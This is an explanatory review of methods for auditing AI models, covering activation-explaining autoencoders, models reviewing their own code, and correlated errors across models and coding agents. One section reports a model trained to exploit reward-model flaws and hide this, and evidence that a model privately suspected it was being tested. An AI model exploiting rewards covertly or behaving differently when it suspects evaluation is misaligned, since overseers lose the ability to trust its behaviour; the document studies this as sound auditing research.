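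Practitioners distrust self-review of code because the auditor is too close to the author. That closeness helps with explaining weights, because the explainer has to interpret another model's internal numbers. But it could also lead both models to make the same mistakes, which these experiments did not measure. Li and colleagues recommend using more rigorous methods to check a model's account of itself when the stakes are high.

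### Turning an activation into text and back

Training on experimental results is limited to questions researchers already know how to answer. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoids this limit. It explains a model's whole internal state at one layer (one stage of the calculation) and one point in the text.

The method starts with two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations at that point as a list of numbers and describes them in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The score is

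$$1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that is no better than guessing the average scores 0. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can be wrong about what an activation does and still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that it only has to identify the activation. Similarly, an engineer could easily find the web shop's shipping function from the summary "Orders of 100 euros or more ship free", even though the summary is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users of these autoencoders nevertheless treat the reconstruction score as their main criterion.

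*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this difference. The true account of an activation won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations. But it won only 56% to 64% (chance is 50%) of comparisons with fluent accounts of the same activation that contained one, two or four false claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased with training in other models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Neither result suggests that more training of this kind will remove the false claims.

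Claims about the input are easier to check than claims about the model's reasoning, because the text is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations were more often right about general themes than specific details, and that claims repeated at several points in the text were more likely to be true. They did not establish whether these patterns also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, so they treat the explanations as hypotheses to check by other methods. Each explanation also takes about 500 tokens, so explaining every point in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

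### What an intervention can settle

The researchers tested some explanations by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's description suggested that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This supports the claim that the state affected the rhyme, although the edit may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse".

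An explanation that attributes a belief to the model is harder to check. Companies test models before release, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the autoencoder's explanations indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned this suspicion.

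These signs tended to become less frequent when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as we would expect if the explanations reflect such a suspicion. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that merely registers artificial-sounding prompts would change in the same way. The results show that something in the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they can't establish that it is a belief about being tested.

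*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a general difficulty in checking whether an explanation is faithful to a model's decision process. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which can give different results for different tasks and models.

One way around this is to train a model to have a known behavior and test whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The researchers had also trained it to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. An auditing agent then had to find out why the model behaved strangely.

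Agents with the autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing any of the model's training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. But sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the planted documents, the search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. At a later layer, its explanations often included individual biases but not the reward model that connected them. The researchers knew which layer to use because earlier work had located the concept there. An auditor of a new model would not have that guidance, or a planted answer to check the explanation against.

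## Does a model catch the faults in code it wrote itself?

Similarity between models helps when one explains another's weights, but it may be a handicap when a model reviews its own code, because whatever led it to write a fault may also lead it to approve the fault. Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) tested this in *Articulate but Wrong* by having 11 models convert old Python programs to the current version of the language and then judge their own conversions.

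Python 2 and Python 3 divide whole numbers differently. In Python 2, `5 / 2` is 2, because dividing one whole number by another gives a whole number. In Python 3, it is 2.5. Take a function that counts the complete pairs in a box of gloves:

```python
def pairs(gloves):
    return gloves / 2
```

The code runs without an error in both versions, but for five gloves it returns 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. A correct conversion would replace `/` with `//`, which still gives 2.

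The researchers used 60 programs of up to ten lines each. Twenty were traps like this one, where a conversion can silently change the result. Another 20 needed a change with an obvious Python 3 equivalent, and 20 controls needed no change. They used three wordings of the request, for a total of 1,980 conversions. Behaviour changed in 39.7% of attempts on the traps, 12.7% on the programs with an obvious equivalent and 7.0% on the controls. Traps involving division and similar arithmetic had the highest rate, at 57%, and most of the models failed on the same few.

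Each model then received the original program and its own conversion in a separate request, and had to judge whether the conversion preserved the program's behaviour. The request did not identify the conversion as the model's own. The models approved 83 of the 262 trap conversions that had changed behaviour (31.7%).

The first of these figures depends on the researchers' requirement that outputs match in both value and numeric type. Python's ordinary equality test treats 2 and 2.0 as equal, so it misses the change in `4 / 2`, which gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.0 in Python 3. Under that looser test, the failure rate on the traps falls to about 26.7%. The paper uses `5 / 2` to explain the drop, but 2 and 2.5 are unequal under either test. The looser test hides a faulty division only if every division tried leaves no remainder.

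The strict test is reasonable, since Python 3 raises an error if 2.0 is used as a position in a list. But for some of the 83 approvals, the only visible change may have been from 2 to 2.0, which is less serious to miss than a result of 2.5 pairs of gloves.

### Stating the difference and approving the code

One model, which Reddy and colleagues call M1, approved all of its failed trap conversions. In one review it correctly explained that `/` gives a whole number in Python 2 but not in Python 3. It then concluded, "Since the candidate code uses the same division operator, the behavior remains the same". But because the operator works differently in Python 3, keeping it changes the result.

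An engineer who skims this review will see an accurate description of the danger and may assume that the model took it into account. However, only one of the three reviews printed in the paper clearly shows the model stating the difference between Python 2 and Python 3 division and then ignoring it. In another, M1 states the Python 2 rule correctly but claims that Python 3 has the same rule. In the third, it says that division works the same way in both. The last two are ordinary factual errors, and all three reviews come from M1, so it is hard to tell how often models state the difference and then ignore it.

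Vagabond Research found a similar contradiction with newer models. The code was meant to export a database table to a file, but it loaded the whole table into memory before writing anything. The review praised it for handling the rows one at a time. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the program would need about 500 gigabytes of memory and would crash.

### How much the models differ

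The average of 31.7% describes almost none of the 11 models. Reddy and colleagues report percentages, from which these counts follow:

| Model | Trap conversions that changed behaviour | Approved by the same model | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| M4 | 22 | 18 | 81.8% |
| M2 | 35 | 27 | 77.1% |
| M8 | 23 | 6 | 26.1% |
| M6 | 34 | 7 | 20.6% |
| Six other models | 123 | 0 | 0% |

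M1, M2 and M4 account for 70 of the 83 approvals. A model's skill at converting code did not predict how well it reviewed its conversions. M5 changed the behaviour of 65% of the traps, more than any other model, but was one of the six models that approved none of their own failures.

The 0% scores alone don't show that a model can tell faulty conversions from correct ones, because a model that rejected every conversion would also score 0%, and the paper does not report how often correct conversions were rejected. Models sometimes reject correct code, and Jin and Chen warn that detailed review prompts can lead models to report errors that do not exist.

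Two of the six models also did strangely badly on the controls, changing the behaviour of 38.3% and 28.3% of programs that needed no work. Some of these failures may be incomplete answers or answers that the researchers' software extracted badly. The researchers found that a simpler extraction method would have raised the failure rate on the controls from 7.0% to about 23%. A reviewer can easily reject garbled code, and these two models account for 68 of the 123 failures that the six rejected.

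The programs were also very short, and several of the models were old, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The models reviewed the code in response to a single plain question and could not run it. A current model with better instructions might do much better on these programs, but a change spread over thousands of lines would be harder to review.

### Favouritism or the same mistake twice

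People often explain failures of self-review by saying that models favour their own work. The best-known evidence is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), where GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles and tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. As the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models preferred those summaries more strongly.

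This suggests that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, although the researchers acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) offer another explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They found that models overrate text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own text predictable, so it would rate that text highly even if it did not recognise it.

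Neither study used code, and what counts as a good summary is partly a matter of taste. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with checkable answers, including programming tasks. Models that wrote more correct programs were also better at telling correct programs from faulty ones (correlation 0.899). So a strong model often prefers its own code because its code is better. But when a large model's own program was wrong and the other was right, the model still chose its own in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

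That looks like favouritism, but a model that got a task wrong may instead be a poor judge of any answer to that task. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the model's wrong answers with another model's wrong answers. If the model was favouring itself, its preference for the wrong answer should mostly disappear.

Most of the apparent self-preference remained when the wrong answers came from other models. On programming tasks, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong program a 37.8% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong programs. Across all the experiments, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries,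 though the researchers used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior.

Some favouritism remains, as Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own wrong programs was 10.3 points above the control. Choosing between two programs is also a different task from finding a fault in one. Still, these results suggest that models approve their own faults mainly because they make the same mistake when checking the code as when writing it.

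The Python experiment also fits this explanation. M1 was not told that it was judging its own work, and it saw none of the conversation that produced the code. If a model wrongly treats division as the same in both versions of Python, it will leave `/` in place when converting a program and approve it when reviewing one. Asking such a model to review more carefully will not help much, because it will check every line against the same false assumption.

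### What the conversation adds

A model that reviews code in the conversation where it wrote the code is at a further disadvantage. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real problems from open-source Python projects, then rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' tests showed which patches worked. In one condition, the model saw the patch in a user's message in a new conversation. In another, the patch was in the model's own previous message. In a third, the model wrote and rated the patch in a single answer.

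The researchers measured how often a model rated a working patch above a failing one. It did so for 99% of pairs in a new conversation, 92% when the patch was in its previous message, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one answer. The ratings of failing patches rose most, which is where bias could do the most harm. In a separate test on insecure patches, one setting made a model five times as likely to approve them.

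The 99% figure is hard to reconcile with other studies of self-review and may depend on which patches were selected. The drop is more informative because the patches did not change. Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new conversation typically changed scores by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably remove the bias.

The bias was also much weaker when the researchers put another model's patch in the same position. A company that tests its self-review system on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models could therefore miss the bias. The company may also be tempted to review code in the original conversation, which costs less because the system can reuse text it has already processed.

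*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a larger effect in 14 models without reasoning training, using mathematics and simple questions instead of code. Tsui put the same error either in the model's own answer or in a user's message. He calls the percentage drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's own answer its blind spot. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5%.

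These models had not made the errors themselves, and starting a new conversation may help much less with errors that a model did make. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These were errors of reasoning and fact, so the share may differ for code, but the result again suggests that many errors survive because the model lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

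*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews done in a new session with reviews done in the session that produced the work. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, then planted 150 errors in them. Reviews in a new session had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a review in a new one. Giving the new session the original request did not help and may have made the review worse.

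Song first reported that a review in a new session was better than a single review in the original one. He withdrew this claim after finding that it depended on one of the three runs and that he could not verify the records of another. His revised result doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because he had planted the errors, and the bias that Khullar and colleagues found is strongest for a model's own mistakes. Song's reviews were also in Korean in the original session and in English in the new one, which may have affected the scores in either direction.

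Starting a new conversation is a sensible precaution because it takes little effort and removes one known source of bias. It doesn't correct a model's false claims about Python, though, and the auditor may still be swayed if it reads the author model's claim that its conversion preserves the original behaviour.

### Older experiments and what has changed

Much of the scepticism about self-review dates from 2023, when *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

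In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) gave models error messages from failed tests, which the models used to explain what was wrong and rewrite the program. The fair comparison is with a model that uses the same effort to write new programs from scratch. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and made one attempt to repair each failed one, its success rate was 5% higher than when it wrote 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and made up to ten attempts to repair each failed one, its success rate was 3% lower than when it wrote 22 new programs.

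GPT-4's repairs seemed to fail mainly because it diagnosed its own mistakes poorly. In a small test, 33.3% of its repairs worked when it used its own explanations of the fault, and 52.6% worked when it used explanations written by people.

These models are long out of date, and developers now train models differently. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in collections for ordinary chat models. In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training a model on just 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after an error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

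So some of the early failures occurred because models tended not to recheck their answers, and newer training has partly changed that. Newer models also know more about code, which should make them less likely to repeat a factual mistake when they review it. But Khullar and colleagues found the bias they described in reasoning models too, so this training has not removed the effect of the conversation.

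### When self-review helps

Self-review can catch many faults if the model has the relevant knowledge and the request brings it to bear. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked five models to write programs for security-sensitive tasks, then used a mathematical solver to find inputs that would trigger a fault. A typical example is a line that reserves memory for a list of n numbers, at 4 bytes each:

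```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

32-bit arithmetic starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295. For n = 1,073,741,825, the program should reserve 4,294,967,300 bytes but reserves only 4. It then writes over memory that holds something else.

The researchers gave each model its own faulty programs and asked it to review them for security. The models flagged 70 of 89, or 78.7%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 67%, and Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its programs. By contrast, telling the models to write secure code lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models could evidently identify many of these faults in review but did not avoid them when writing the code.

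The 78.7% probably overstates how well models catch their own faults. Every program in the review test was faulty, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the prompt told the models what kind of fault to look for. When Vagabond Research asked only for a general review, newer models missed most of the failures in their own code. The two studies used different faults, but a company that relies on self-review would do well to ask about specific dangers and to include correct code when it tests how well the review works.

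Letting the model run its code changes the task more than any wording of the prompt does. M1 had to predict what Python would do, and it predicted wrongly. An agent that runs both versions of the glove program with an input of 5 will see 2 from one and 2.5 from the other, whatever it expected. It still has to choose an input that exposes the difference, because with 4 gloves the results are 2 and 2.0, which Python's `==` treats as equal.

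## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

If a model converts code from Python 2 to Python 3 as if division worked the same way in both, it will probably approve the faulty result when it reviews its own work. Having a different model review the code helps only if that model doesn't share the mistake. Researchers have therefore measured how often different models make mistakes in the same places and compared this with the rate expected by chance.

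### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they give the same answer. If two models each answer 90% of a set of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of the questions, so they agree at least that often. Two models with 50% accuracy and unrelated mistakes are both right on only 25%. The first pair agrees more often only because its models are more accurate.

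One solution is to measure how often both models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. If each question has four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

However, this measure doesn't show how often the models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each miss 10 questions out of 100, with only one in common. If they give the same wrong answer to that question, their agreement when both are wrong is 100%, although they fail together on only 1 question in 100. For an audit, how often they fail together matters more, because an auditor that doesn't recognise a fault lets it through, whatever the reason.

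*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of overlap in one measure. The measure is the models' actual agreement minus the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies, divided by the largest value that this difference could have. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, 1 means they always agree, and a negative score means they agree less often than unrelated models would.

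For example, take two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would give the same wrong answer on a third of that 4%, so they would agree on about 65.3% in total. If they actually agree on 75%, they exceed this by 9.7 percentage points out of a possible 34.7, which gives a score of 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so that narrowly preferring an answer doesn't count the same as being certain of it.

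### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly using answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. When two of the 71 models on Stanford University's Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. The chance rate was lower because most of the questions had ten options. Every pair of models on this leaderboard agreed more often than chance.

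When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6 points. More accurate models also agreed more when both were wrong, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. On Helm, accuracy made a larger difference than having the same developer. A company that picks the best model from each of two developers may therefore get a pair whose errors are more alike than those of two weaker models.

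Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Buying models from different companies evidently doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

But unrelated models can also give the same wrong answer. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats them all alike. If the answer key itself contains a mistake, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error. More accurate models would do this more often, so mistakes in the key could explain part of the rise in shared errors with accuracy.

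Shared errors limit what a company gains by asking several models and taking the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote gives no way to identify that model when most of the others are wrong.

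### More capable models and more similar errors

Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Their similarity score adjusts for accuracy, but it was still higher in the more capable groups.

They also tested whether models judge similar models more favourably. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from many models as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same test, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

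Judges tended to give higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. When the researchers controlled for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Goel and colleagues compare AI judges that favour similar models to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their simpler explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that most of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers remains when another model's wrong answers replace its own.

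Many of the models in these two studies are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. The average correlation between a leading model and a model whose weights are public was only 0.07. A weaker model might therefore catch some errors that two leading models share, but it would also make more of its own.

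Even a correlation between pairs of models can understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted a far lower rate. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per company. Two models may seem usefully different on most questions and still fail with all the others on a small group of hard ones.

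Almost all of these figures come from questions with a fixed set of answers. Code isn't chosen from a list, and there are many ways to write a correct program, so errors in code might be more varied. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) supports this to some extent. Seven models wrote 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed, and the types of error varied strongly between models and between programming languages. But these failures are easy to notice, and an auditor matters most for programs that run normally and give a wrong result. To find out whether different models' programs go wrong in the same cases, researchers have to run them on the same inputs.

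### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers worried about shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs for the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used a related design, with two programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected.

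In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives radar reflections as points on a plane, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and knew they must not discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

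Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The researchers used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same test if their failures were independent. They worked out the chance that none fails and the chance that exactly one does, then subtracted both from 1.

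According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), if the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 127 of a million tests. The actual number was 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same habits at the same university.

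Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but covered only one of the two ways this can happen. Because of this omission, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first program also failed.

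Programs can also fail together without having the same fault. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. Finding no common mistake in the code of two programs is therefore weak evidence that they will fail separately.

Knight and Leveson's critics included Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, who argued that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had never tested their own programs for independence. A group led by NASA tested 20 other programs and also found that their failures were not independent.

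Dependent failures make voting less reliable than the theory predicts, but voting still helped the students' programs a great deal. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI agents. They used 23 models across five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, once per language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entrance tests, and the researchers ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

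| Programs | Number of programs | Tests with two or more failures, if independent | Tests with two or more failures, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 27 | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, all languages | 48 | 115 | 429 |
| Agents, Python only | 18 | 24 | 419 |
| Agents, Rust only | 17 | 5 | 419 |
| Agents, Pascal only | 13 | 3 | 419 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence would predict, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. This lower ratio does not show that the agents' failures are closer to independent, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and a program that fails so often would fairly often fail together with others by chance. Excluding it reduces the expected number of joint failures from 115 to about 30 but hardly changes the observed number.

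Changing the programming language left almost the same set of failures. Each of the three languages has 419 tests on which two programs in that language failed together. The total of 429 includes all of these tests, so any two languages must have at least 409 of them in common. Shape of Code's count differs slightly from the paper's, with 424 to 426 joint failures per language, but leads to the same conclusion.

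Changing the agent made little more difference. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). However, none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entrance tests failed on any of the million inputs. Choosing Codex would have prevented these failures, but nobody could have known that from the entrance tests.

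Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 2.5. With a given radius of 2.2, the points fit, but a program with this fault answers that they do not.

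Ron and colleagues then formed every group of three programs and took each group's majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, even though the failures are not independent.

The average overstates how much voting helped a typical program. One very bad program raises the average for single programs, but the other two members of a group can usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for single programs is about 173, so much of the drop to 131 comes from outvoting it. Voting couldn't remove the geometry mistake when two members of a group shared it. In the worst groups, the vote still failed on 419 inputs.

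The chance of getting a program with no failures may be a more useful measure. It was 27 in 48, or 56%, for a single program and 68% for a group of three, which is a real but modest improvement for running three programs instead of one. Voting reduced the average failure rate of the students' programs by about 94%, compared with 66% for the AI-generated programs. Both experiments used only one specification, and Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so the percentages could easily change in a repeat.

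### Twelve models and 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens with other tasks. The researchers had 12 models write programs for 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the other tests the remaining programs failed.

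They calculate how many failures two programs should share by chance. If one program fails $F_i$ of $T$ tests and the other fails $F_j$, the expected number of shared failures is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_iF_j}{T}$$

Suppose one program fails 20 of 200 tests and another fails 30. The second fails 15% of all the tests, so if their failures were unrelated, it should fail about 15% of the 20 that the first fails, which is 20 × 30 / 200 = 3.

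If the programs actually share 15 failures, we need to know whether luck could plausibly explain the difference. For two programs whose failures are unrelated, the variance of the number of shared failures is

$$\text{Var}_{ij} = \frac{F_iF_j(T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)} = \frac{20 \times 30 \times 180 \times 170}{200^2 \times 199} \approx 2.31$$

The standard deviation, which describes how much the number typically varies by luck, is the square root of this, or about 1.52. Fifteen shared failures are 12 more than expected, so

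$$z = \frac{15 - 3}{1.52} \approx 7.9$$

Unrelated programs rarely produce a value above about 2, so 7.9 is very strong evidence that these two tend to fail on the same tests.

In the actual study, the average z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs. That is far below the made-up 7.9, but each problem had only about ten ordinary tests. With so few tests, z can't exceed 3 even if two programs fail exactly the same ones, so 2.04 is high. On inputs at the edge of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted number, the average was 3.39. There were about twice as many of these tests, which alone raises z, so the two averages don't show how much more alike the failures are on these inputs.

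The researchers also calculated how much voting would improve reliability if the failures were independent, then divided the actual improvement by that amount. A score of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would with independent failures, and 0 means that it didn't help at all.

| Programs in the vote | Score, different models | Score, one model only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

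Across all combinations, a vote of five programs scored 0.44. A single program completely solved 88% of problems and a vote of five solved 91%, but the vote would have solved roughly 95% if the programs had failed independently. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages, and changing the prompt made very little difference. For all 12 models, voting with other models' programs worked better than voting with more of the model's own.

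But no combination of models beat the best single one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS solved 98% of the problems that counted towards its score, while the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Nogueira and colleagues advise companies to test their strongest model alone before paying for several. Like the vote on Colombian law, this shows that adding a different model can worsen the result if that model is weaker.

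Counting failed tests can also hide shared mistakes. In one problem, programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected, based on their layout. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but when the researchers read the code, they found that most of the programs made the same basic mistake of relying on general quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the position of each value.

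Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that better models make more similar errors when answering questions, but in this study the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The least similar pair was GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a z of 0.80, and the most similar pair of different models was two weak ones, with a z of 2.40. The weaker models shared simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided, such as using methods too slow for large inputs.

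Both results may be right. As models improve, they might first stop sharing easy mistakes, then begin to share the few difficult ones that remain. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models then available, so they may have observed only the first stage. They also used a different measure, which counts whether programs fail the same tests, even if their wrong outputs differ. The finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes is therefore well supported for question answering but not yet for code.

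### Why models fail together

An ambiguous specification can lead several models to make the same mistake. Suppose the web shop's owner asks for free shipping on orders of 100 euros or more but doesn't say whether this means the total before or after a discount. If the owner meant the total after the discount and every model assumes the total before it, every model's code will have the same fault. Shape of Code notes that people often blame shared mistakes on the specification, but reports no known published study that tests this.

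Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the agents' errors. That explanation fits a smaller group of faults, where the specification didn't clearly define how to calculate an angle and two reasonable methods gave different results after rounding. It is less convincing for the main fault. The programs had to determine whether the points could fit inside a circle, and those that used the circle through all three points simply got it wrong.

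Knight and Leveson also rejected ambiguity as the cause of the students' shared faults, because they had improved the specification after an earlier experiment revealed problems with it. The contest problems were also precise, and the programs still failed together. Shared mistakes can therefore occur without ambiguity, though it probably adds to them in everyday work, where requests are much less precise.

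Some cases are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, their answers were surprisingly similar, and Eckhardt and Lee's mathematical model shows how such differences in difficulty make separately written programs fail together. Two AI models could therefore make the same mistakes even if their training had nothing in common. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, and models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. At that correlation, averaging estimates from 30 models reduces error less than averaging two independent ones.

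Difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why models make the same mistakes, however. Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models was only slightly higher on harder questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that the correlation between leading models stayed almost the same after adjusting for difficulty. But it measured difficulty by the errors of models with public weights. Leading models may still fail on questions that those models usually get right, so the test can't fully rule out difficulty as the cause.

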